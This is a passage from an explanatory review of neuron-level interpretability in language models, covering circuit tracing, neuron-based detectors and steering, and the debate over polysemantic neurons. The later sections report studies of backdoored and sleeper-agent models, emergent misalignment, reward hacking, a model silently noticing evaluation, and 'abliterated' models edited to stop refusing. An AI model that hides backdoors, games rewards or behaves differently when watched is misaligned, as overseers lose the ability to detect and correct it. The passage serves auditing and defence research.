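To connect the neurons, the tool repeats the calculation with a later neuron's activation as the output, which shows how much of that activation came from each earlier neuron. It blocks paths through the MLP layers in between, so each connection represents a direct effect. In the grammar experiment, these direct connections gave more faithful circuits than connections that included those paths. Reaching 80% faithfulness still took about 100,000 direct connections, so a readable diagram leaves out nearly all of them.

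The six groups match those from the Claude study, though the "Dallas" group includes a neuron that is mostly about Houston. The match is weaker evidence than the steering results, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had 257 neurons to choose from.

For each group, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. The model's top answer changed for every group except "state", each time in the way the group's label suggests. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. This fits the two-step route well, because if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, suppressing those neurons shouldn't produce another state's capital. But they chose a separate multiplier for each group, and −4 is a much stronger intervention than ablation, because it reverses the sign of the activations and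 makes them four times as large.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23, was tested more broadly, on all 50 questions, with multipliers from 0 to 2. Steering this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The model then outputs a state such as "Texas", so it appears to have completed the first step but not the second.

### Sorting the neurons automatically

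Picking 23 neurons out of 257 by hand takes an expert's time, and the expert may see what they hope to find. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the job. For each neuron, it makes two lists. One shows how much of the neuron's activation came from each token of the prompt, and the other shows how much the neuron promotes or suppresses each candidate answer.

These lists cover the whole prompt, whereas top passages and promoted words describe what happens around the token where a neuron fires. In Llama, the eight tokens before a neuron fired explained its firing well only in the first three layers. The layer 0 neuron with the biggest effect on the next word fired on an earlier token more than half the time.

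The software groups two neurons if both of their lists are similar. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18. This keeps neurons that push the answer in opposite directions out of the same group. Language models then describe each group. Their descriptions of what drives a group scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and their descriptions of its effect on the answer scored better (0.81 against 0.65), though the software could keep the best of 20 attempts.

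The 50 capital questions yielded 64 groups of neurons. For the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group that normally suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. These ablations are more convincing than the hand-made version because they don't require choosing a multiplier.

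The results were less clear in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half involving countries. They mainly used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparse features, and had GPT-5 mini group the features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 questions. When they repeated the procedure on neurons, GPT-5 mini could place only 21.6% of them in a group, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features.

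The gap is partly due to the different totals. Patel and colleagues kept about 148 neurons per question but only 45 transcoder features, while the numbers assigned to a group were similar, at 32 neurons and 27 features. The question about Burlington is more worrying, because the transcoder version has a group for Vermont and the neuron version has none. Either the neurons that represent "Vermont" weren't kept, or their descriptions didn't mention it.

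Sensible labels don't guarantee a useful explanation. When Patel and colleagues traced about 200 additions using the transcoder features, a judge given a group's description could pick out its member from ten candidates 87% of the time. But only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to a step of arithmetic, and most just named a digit or symbol in the question.

### A small study of Gemma-2-2B

*do we need sparsity afterall* describes a project that took about 20 hours and calls the results highly experimental. The project is close to what a hobbyist could do with a coding agent, and it shows how well attribution predicts the effect of a real intervention.

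The method compares two prompts, one about the capital of the state containing Dallas and one about the capital of the state containing San Francisco. It calculates each neuron's attribution by multiplying its difference in activation between the prompts by the gradient of the "Sacramento" score minus the "Austin" score. It then gives the neurons with the highest attributions their San Francisco activations while the model reads the Dallas prompt. In layer 19, this moved "Sacramento" from 6.15 points behind "Austin" to 0.43 behind and raised its probability from 0.07% to 15.4%. Attribution had predicted a gain of 7.70 points, about a third more than the actual gain of 5.71.

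According to the post's summary, the change came from a single neuron, number 270. According to the detailed account, several neurons changed at several tokens, and neuron 270 was responsible for 70% to 80% of the predicted effect. The experiment came after nine failed attempts with other approaches, and earlier results had guided the choice of layer. In later runs, changing neurons in several layers made "Sacramento" overtake "Austin" in 9 of 12 cases, sometimes with only five neurons from layers 18 to 25. Reversing the differences reversed the effect in all 12 cases.

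Random neurons did almost nothing, but comparing against them is the low bar that the commenter quoted earlier objected to. Choosing the neurons on one pair of cities and testing them on another would be more informative. The author also reports that the selected neurons had sharper activation peaks than average (7.95 standard deviations against 4.13) and suggests that they are easier to interpret. The selected neurons' peaks varied so much (a spread of 11.62) that a few extreme ones may account for much of the difference. The author is reasonably confident that small sets of influential neurons exist, but less confident that people can interpret them or that the result holds for other tasks and models.

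Changing 2,000 neurons didn't stop the instruction-tuned version of Gemma from refusing a request, but copying the whole residual stream from another prompt, at every layer and token, did. The author suspects that attention, where neuron circuits are weakest, plays a central role in refusal.

### What a circuit leaves out

RelP holds attention patterns fixed. It can trace the information that attention carries from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not what caused the model to attend to "Dallas". Suppose the last token gives 80% of its attention to "Dallas", which carries 5 units of "Texas", and 20% to a token that carries none. It receives 4 units. If a neuron caused this split, and the shares would be 20% and 80% without it, ablating the neuron would cut the 4 units to 1, but RelP would attribute none of this effect to the neuron.

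The final tests use the original model, where attention can change freely, so omitting an important neuron might lower faithfulness, but the tests wouldn't identify the missing neuron. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues say they haven't yet studied how MLP neurons influence attention patterns. A user can check for missed neurons by ablating the low-scoring ones in large batches. If a batch changes the answer, the user can halve it and repeat, narrowing 459,000 neurons to one in about 19 rounds. A coding agent can do this unattended. The faithfulness test for neurons also leaves attention running, so "200 neurons are enough" means 200 neurons plus all of the model's attention layers.

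Ablating neurons one at a time can make them seem unimportant when one can back up another. Suppose neuron A contributes 5 points to an answer and neuron B contributes 4, but a later layer uses only the larger contribution. A's attribution is 5 and B's is 0. Ablating A removes only 1 point, because B takes over, and ablating B removes none, but ablating both removes all 5. Most of the 64 groups in the capitals experiment had little effect when ablated alone, and so did the hand-picked "state" group. Some of them are probably irrelevant and some may have backups, but we can't tell which from these results.

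The completeness test is the best way to check for backup neurons outside the circuit, since they would keep the behaviour going after the circuit is removed. The grammar circuit passed this test. For the capitals question, Arora and colleagues instead steered and ablated groups of neurons, so it is less clear whether other neurons could also produce "Austin".

Testing too few prompts can mislead. The Dallas question is the standard example, but it gives better results than the other questions here. Arora and colleagues ablated the same kinds of neuron group on questions whose answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. The table gives the probability of the correct capital. The unedited figures for Sacramento and Atlanta are estimates, based on groups whose removal made almost no difference.

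| Group set to zero | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | about 94% | about 34% |
| "Capital city first token" | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| The group for the city and its state | 52.7% | 89.1% | 5.5% |
| "Capital city initiation" | 87.9% | 93.8% | 15.9% |
| "State name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |

Only the first group behaves the same way every time. The group for Dallas and Texas looks essential to its question, but the matching group for Los Angeles and California has little effect. Without any edits, the model seems to get the last question wrong, preferring "Georgia". Removing the "state name bias" group corrects this but also lowers "Sacramento" by 20 points, so it isn't a general fix for geography questions.

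All 50 questions also use the same sentence with only the city changed. The circuit for "the capital of the state containing" might not be the one the model uses for "Dallas is in a state governed from which city?", and checking would take a few minutes. It would be sensible to choose neurons on one set of questions, then ablate them on questions with new cities and new wordings, and on some questions unrelated to capitals, whose answers should stay the same.

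## Can selected neurons replace trained tools for detection, steering and auditing?

Training a probe (a small classifier on a model's activations) or making a contrastive steering vector requires labelled examples. Neurons are already in the model, so someone who could find the right ones from existing descriptions could have a detector or a steering vector within minutes.

In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap compared selected neurons in open-weight models with trained tools for detecting harmful text and for steering. They then used neurons to investigate models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Neurons were useful for all three jobs, though classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better detectors.

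### Choosing neurons without labels

The user starts with a written description, such as "emails that trick people into giving up a password". Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the J-lens readings of their output vectors.

A similarity search typically turns the request and each neuron's description into vectors and ranks the neurons by cosine similarity. This takes seconds, even for the 917,504 poles of Llama-3.1-8B. An agent is slower, but it can notice when a neuron's description looks promising but the passages that activate it most are about something else. A sensible combination is to use the search to pick a few hundred neurons and have the agent read those.

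When choosing neurons for a detector, the passages and descriptions are the most important evidence, because the neurons must fire on the right text. A steering vector needs neurons that write the right thing, so the J-lens reading matters most there. A search of the descriptions for "John", for example, would miss the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe.

Tigges and colleagues' tests against random text suggest that descriptions are good enough for such a search. But a detector has to separate harmful text from harmless text on the same subject, which is much harder.

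The method is label-free only if the agent chooses the neurons before testing them. If it picks ten neurons, scores them on labelled test passages and then replaces the worst three, it has used the labels to choose neurons, and the final score partly reflects that selection.

### Detecting harmful text

The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. This makes sense for phishing, for example. An email designed to steal passwords rarely contains the word "phishing", so keyword search misses it. Similarity search compares the email with a short description, which may also match a bank's genuine security notice. A neuron in the middle of a model fires after earlier layers have combined the email's request, the sender's claimed identity and the threat to close the account.

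A detector built from neurons has to reduce thousands of activations to one score per text. One simple method takes each neuron's strongest activation at the chosen pole, divides it by that neuron's largest value in a reference corpus, and averages the results across neurons. Three neurons for passwords, urgency and banks might reach 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 on a phishing email, for a score of 0.7. A genuine security notice might get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, for a score of 0.5.

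Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features with forum tags by counting the share of tokens on which a feature was active. This method suits harm detection less well, because three dangerous tokens in a document of 1,000 make up only 0.3% of it. Taking the maximum activation across tokens would catch them.

Setting the threshold requires only harmless examples. A user who can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages can score 100,000 of them and set the threshold at the 100th highest score. Measuring how many harmful messages the detector misses still requires harmful examples.

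Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons. This is probably because the language model's training shaped each neuron to help predict text, which doesn't always require the distinctions a user cares about. A news report about phishing may set off all three neurons in the example. If a probe's training data includes such reports labelled as harmless, the probe can learn to give less weight to the subject and more to signs of an attempt to deceive.

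Labels may also cost less than they seem to. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe so simple that it has no weights to train. It averages the activations of the positive examples to get ā⁺ and those of the negative ones to get ā⁻, and then scores a new activation x by

score(x) = cos(x, ā⁺) − cos(x, ā⁻).

If ā⁺ is (0.6, 0.8), ā⁻ is (1, 0) and x is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, so x looks slightly more like the positives. For probes with trained weights, the paper corrects for the shortage of positives by giving each positive more weight in the training loss, which worked better than sampling positives more often.

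This weakens the case for label-free detectors quite a lot. Anyone who can describe phishing well enough to choose neurons can probably write ten phishing emails, or have an agent write them. The main danger is that the probe learns a style that the ten emails share but real ones don't have. Neurons avoid this problem because nobody fits them to the examples.

*NeuroActiSep* (2026) combines the two approaches to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It trains a linear classifier on the activations of a small set of neurons, and such classifiers could outperform probes trained on the residual stream. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selected neurons did better than the average for random neurons from the same layers, for every model and every number of neurons tested. Outside TriviaQA, they did better only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and,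 by a slight margin, up to 128 in Llama. A few hundred random neurons could recover much of the signal.

The choice of starting neurons matters less when there are labels, because the fitted weights can combine many different sets of neurons into a good detector. Without labels, the detector's quality depends entirely on that choice. The *NeuroActiSep* result is also a reason not to assume that a neuron that detects something well is where the model stores it, since hundreds of other neurons may carry the same information.

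Neurons are most useful before anyone has collected examples, when the target changes often, or when the user wants to know why the detector fired. An alarm from the "passwords" neuron is easier to investigate than a high score from a vector with 4,096 fitted weights. A probe is the better choice for one well-defined target that someone has to monitor for months, especially if misses could do serious harm. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task, is a good case for probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes trained to detect it efficiently in real time.

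A user can also use neurons to find training data for a probe. They might run the neuron detector over 100,000 messages and read the 200 with the highest scores. If 60 are phishing, the other 140 are harmless messages that are especially easy to confuse with phishing, and together they make a very good training set. It helps to add phishing messages from other sources where possible, because otherwise the probe may miss the same kinds of phishing that the neurons miss.

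### Steering with output vectors

Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of their selected neurons steered about as well as trained methods. This result is better than the one for detection, and more surprising, because nobody had optimised these vectors for the target behaviours.

Matching a trained tool with a neuron is more impressive when the tool works well. Shone and Dunlap call any tool "trained" if it needs a dictionary of features or labelled examples, which covers methods that differed widely in quality in AxBench. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than averaged differences while preserving the quality of the text. Matching the averaged difference of 100 contrasting pairs would therefore be a weaker result than matching a vector optimised directly. Prompting beat every vector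 in AxBench, so a user who can write an instruction should also compare the neuron with prompting.

The Neuron Persona Library pushed single neurons far beyond their natural range, and combining neurons may avoid this problem. In the invented example from that discussion, a neuron at its natural maximum added a vector of length 4 to a stream of length 40. If a user adds the output vectors of several related neurons that are at right angles to each other, the total length grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Four neurons add a vector of length 8, or 20% of the stream's length, and 25 add a vector of length 20. Each neuron stays within its natural range, although ordinary text would rarely bring all of them to their maximum together.

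Adding vectors assumes that their effects also add up, but Hewitt shows that they don't always. In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments don't show that neurons commonly behave this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. Still, a good result for each neuron alone, or for the group at half strength, doesn't guarantee a good result for the group at full strength, so users should test the exact combination and strength they plan to use.

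The J-lens can also produce steering vectors without using any neurons, which takes less compute. The lens scores a word by taking the dot product of that word's vector u with J·h. If we ignore the final rescaling, this score rises fastest when h moves along Jᵀu, so a single multiplication turns a word's vector into a steering vector. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, inverted the lens to make steering vectors from a few words, using Qwen3-1.7B on a MacBook. The vectors worked very well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but they were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture.

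This would make a good control for neuron steering. Suppose a user chooses a neuron because the J-lens decodes its output vector as "formal" and "sincerely". If a vector built from those two words steers equally well, the neuron adds nothing beyond the words. If the neuron steers better, its output vector probably contains something useful that the words leave out. The difference should be largest for the complex behaviours where Makwana's vectors worked poorly.

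### Comparing a finetuned model with its base

Model diffing examines what differs between two models instead of studying either from scratch. Anthropic compares it to a programmer reviewing a software update by looking only at the lines that changed. Neurons suit model diffing well because neuron 2,760 of layer 28 in the finetuned model started out as the same neuron in the base model. Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the two models wouldn't have matching features.

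Write a and w for the neuron's activation and output vector in the base model, and a′ and w′ for the same quantities in the finetuned one. On the same token, the change in what the neuron adds to the stream is

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w).

The first part comes from the change in the neuron's activation, and the second from the change in its output vector. Suppose the neuron with output vector (0.5, −1, 0) and activation −2.64 has output vector (0.5, −1, 0.1) and activation −5 after finetuning. The first part is then (−1.18, 2.36, 0) and the second is (0, 0, −0.5), so most of the change comes from the activation.

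Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, existing descriptions of the base model's neurons remain useful for its finetuned versions, and an auditor only needs to find the neurons whose use has changed.

They tested the idea on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it. There were three kinds:

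- A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment** occurs when a model finetuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.
- In **subliminal learning**, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text seems to have nothing to do with the trait.

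Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped an auditor uncover what the finetuning had hidden. They also examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Starting from the weights has a clear advantage with backdoors, because the changed weights are there whether or not the trigger appears in the input. Ordinary text will probably never contain the trigger, so an auditor who compares activations on it may see nothing unusual in the relevant neurons. Subliminal learning gives a different reason to look inside the model, because reading the training data wouldn't reveal the trait.

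A large change in a neuron's weights doesn't prove that the neuron matters, though. LoRA usually changes every neuron in a layer a little, and some of the 459,000 neurons will rank highest by weight change whatever the training data. An auditor can finetune the base model on the same amount of harmless text, rank the neurons again, and discard those that top both rankings. This would also filter out changes that almost any finetuning causes, such as a slight weakening of the model's safety training.

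The auditor can test whether the remaining neurons are necessary for the hidden behaviour by copying their base weights back into the finetuned model. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 numbers, so restoring 20 neurons changes about 246,000 of the model's 8 billion weights. If the behaviour disappears and everything else stays the same, those neurons were necessary for it. If the behaviour remains, finetuning may have put it partly in attention or in other neurons.

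Steering may fail to suppress a backdoor even when a probe can detect it. Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a probe built from six questions could detect when a backdoored model was about to behave dangerously. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same questions and used it to steer 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

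The result fits the difference between reading a model's activations and writing to them. A probe is trained to find a direction that separates two kinds of activation, whether or not later layers respond to that direction. A neuron has one vector for reading and another for writing. This may give neurons an advantage here, and running them on the same 16 models would be a good test. The test should score written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

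### From altered models to ordinary ones

The detection and steering results don't depend on a planted behaviour, so they should carry over fairly well to other open-weight models with good neuron descriptions. The audit results are harder to generalise, because model organisms are easier to audit than most models people worry about.

Finding out what a model was finetuned on can be easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after narrow finetuning, using only the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the finetuning. The difference still carried strong traces of the subject of the finetuning, which they could interpret by reading the difference or by steering with it.

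When an auditor finds the subject using neurons, a much simpler tool may therefore have found it too. That tool needs only a few lines of code to average the difference over a few hundred texts and steer with the result. To justify the extra work, neurons would have to beat it or provide something it lacks. They do show which existing functions the finetuning used, and that may matter more for understanding emergent misalignment than for identifying its training data.

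Ordinary training after pretraining teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, write code and use tools. Many neurons are therefore likely to change for legitimate reasons, and those tied to an unwanted trait need not be at the top of the list. A harder test would mix the narrow data with much more ordinary chat and measure how small the narrow share can get before the audit fails.

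Shared models on Hugging Face fall in between. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited them to stop refusing requests. Most come from individuals. An auditor can compare every neuron with the public original, but the announced edit also changes the weights, and those changes could hide a backdoor. These models seem the most useful place to try the method next.

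Some evidence already suggests that trained tools can help audit an ordinary model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together, one to turn an activation into a written explanation and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. Agents given these explanations did better than baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. Anthropic also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped find cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers backed up those findings with independent methods.

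That kind of audit requires training two further models, though it doesn't start from a comparison between two models. Using neurons takes far fewer resources for someone who already has a suitable base model and its descriptions. The need for tools of either kind is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an auditor to read.

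Anthropic's AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, makes a fair comparison of the methods possible. An experimenter could mix these models with others finetuned on harmless data and give each auditing agent either neurons, averaged activation differences or no internal access, without telling it which models are which. The harmless models matter because an agent that expects a hidden behaviour can usually find a few suspicious-looking neurons. If it reports a problem in half of the harmless models, its successes on the AuditBench models are much weaker evidence that its method works.

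## Is a single neuron the right unit to study?

A neuron can work as a detector or a steering vector without being a natural part of the model's computation. Even a few hundred random neurons made a decent hallucination detector. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons are natural parts and that researchers had misread the evidence against this view. He was partly correcting his own work, since he had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Several well-known researchers objected within days, but two technical studies in November supported much of his argument.

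The two sides often argue about different claims because "understanding neurons" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a person can say briefly what a single neuron responds to or adds, that the descriptions of all the neurons together account for everything the model computes, or that those descriptions let someone predict what the model will do. Every neuron could have a clear description while the descriptions together leave out half of the computation, and a complete account could be too long to use for prediction.

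### The case against neurons

Shone and Dunlap attribute the move away from studying single neurons to three observations. The best known is that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compares a neuron that fires on French text with one that fires on six unrelated phrases. If the six phrases are equally common, someone who sees the second neuron fire has only a one-in-six chance of guessing which phrase is present.

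*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. This is evidently the figure that Cammarata quotes from his own project at OpenAI. The essay also says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in a realistic image or text model had found polysemantic ones.

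Representations also seem to change from layer to layer. If a direction stands for France in layer 10 and for something else in layer 20, the meaning of a neuron's output vector depends on which later layer uses it. Researchers would then need a separate dictionary for every layer and couldn't compare neurons from different layers.

Finally, facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Suppose "Paris" leads the next candidate by 10 points and 40 neurons supply a quarter of a point each. Ablating any one neuron leaves a lead of 9.75, so an experimenter who tests neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Editing one neuron could not correct the fact either.

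### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

According to the usual account, given for example in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, the cat-and-car neuron "just happened" to end up with two unrelated features. On this view the pairing is arbitrary, and the network might as easily have paired cats with teapots.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. If so, cats and cars are two examples of one pattern, which would also have to include cat legs, since the neuron responds to those too. One could test this by showing the network other V-shaped things, such as a flock of geese or a neckline, and then cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V, such as a car from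 behind. The neuron should respond to the first set of images but not the second.

The same 2020 paper described a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a spare combination of neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. If so, some later neuron should respond to the combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does. This is a strong point because it tests an implication of superposition on the example that introduced the idea.

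He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. That is weaker evidence, since most researchers stopped tracing circuits through neurons by hand and turned to SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to split some polysemantic neurons in the same vision model into cleaner features. But this doesn't settle whether a neuron detects one thing or several, because an SAE could separate Vs on cats from Vs on cars even if the neuron simply responds to Vs.

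Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The last layer of the original had almost no interpretable neurons. He added architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had coarser neurons. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have combined them the most.

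This evidence counts somewhat against superposition, but it comes from looking at neurons one at a time. A small network might have a neuron that responds to cars in general and still tell taxis from vans by small differences across its other neurons. Elhage and colleagues' paper on superposition is about this kind of feature, since its working definition of a feature is roughly something that a large enough network would give its own neuron. One could look for such features by training one probe to separate taxis from vans using the small network's whole layer, and another using only its car neurons. If the first probe does much better, the network represents the difference in a combination of neurons that no single neuron's page would show.

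Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things that are related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers, because the link between them is visible only by following the neuron through training.

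A clever reader can connect almost any two things in two or three steps, so a connection may be spurious. Cammarata guards against this by watching real neurons during training instead of inventing a chain afterwards, and for InceptionV1 he followed the least legible neurons he could find. A control would still help, such as mixing the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them as one neuron's, and counting how often a reader finds a plausible link.

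### What the 90% counts

After preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had a single main job, including those that also had minor offshoots of that job. About 7% had two related jobs, and he couldn't yet explain the other 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with one main job on each side would be somewhat lower, at 81% if a neuron's two poles were independent. The model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2–4% would be between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained poles.

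Cammarata gives many caveats for the 90%, mostly about weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the era. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. A rater with a low threshold might count three functions for a neuron where a rater with a high threshold counts only one. The count also varies with depth in the model, and with whether an idiom and its translation count as one thing. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

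The audit can also make neurons look worse than they are. The tool looked only at the preceding text, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron that turned out to be cases where "boat" was the next word. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important. He had removed the score from the essay, but early readers wanted at least a rough number.

The 1.7% result from 2023 and the 90% result from 2026 are hard to compare because the two tests measure very different things. OpenAI tested whether a short explanation could account for most of the variation in a neuron's activations, and messy weak activations easily prevent this. Cammarata tests whether a rater judges one pole to have one main theme. The models and tools have also improved, but no one can say by how much without running both tests on the same model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,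 thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

The 90% figure would be much more informative alongside the same figure for random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in 82% of the random directions they were shown in BERT. Those directions came from a different part of a much older model, but if 80% of random mixtures of Qwen's neurons also had "one main job", we would learn little from the audit about neurons in particular.

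### How few activations a model needs

If weak activations make neurons hard to describe, it matters how much the model depends on those activations. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts, and one shared expert processes every token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert alone. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

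The researchers also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. So a description of the *Titanic* neuron can probably leave out the steam engines without losing much. The stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely the researchers could describe it.

A 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible, though. If every tenfold increase in training compute lowered the loss by 10%, the rise would be equivalent to training the model with about half the compute. An average over ordinary text can also hide larger damage to rarer abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive ones that a gated neuron produces when both of its inputs are negative. OLMo's "again" neuron showed its clearest pattern in this state. Some small activations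 do seem to matter, so it seems risky to ignore activations based on size alone.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that these sparsity figures all come from one model, and repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through every neuron, and six used experts. The test fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token went up. The other families showed the same pattern:

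| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even the largest Gemma needed nearly three times the share of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of that gap comes from the shared expert. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons, the share kept in the model that Goodfire tested rose from 7.8% to about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of automatically keeping those in the shared expert, lowered the share to 12%.

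The post's title claims more than these results support. A rising count doesn't make any one neuron harder to read. Cammarata's account may even lead us to expect the rise, since his larger vision networks had several specific car neurons where the smaller ones had one. But a rising count does make a complete explanation longer. At ten seconds per description, reading about the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs for a single token would take 33 days without a break.

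The post also found that neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, which bears more directly on readability. Their strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Cammarata's audits found dense models and models with experts roughly similar, which is somewhat reassuring. inneratom-ai is also preparing a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

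### Counting jobs by what a neuron does

Whether cats and cars count as "one thing" is partly a matter of taste. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by looking at how the model uses each activation. They trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used it, then group similar traces and call each group a mode.

This method could settle the argument about the V in the cat-and-car neuron. The neuron has one mode if the same edge detectors drive it for both cats and cars, and the same later neurons use its output each time. It has two if fur and ear detectors drive it for cats, wheel detectors drive it for cars, and different later neurons use its output in each case, regardless of what a person thinks the pictures have in common.

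Most of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. The number of groups depends on how similar two traces have to be to be grouped together, but the study includes random directions as a baseline, which the 90% figure lacks. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

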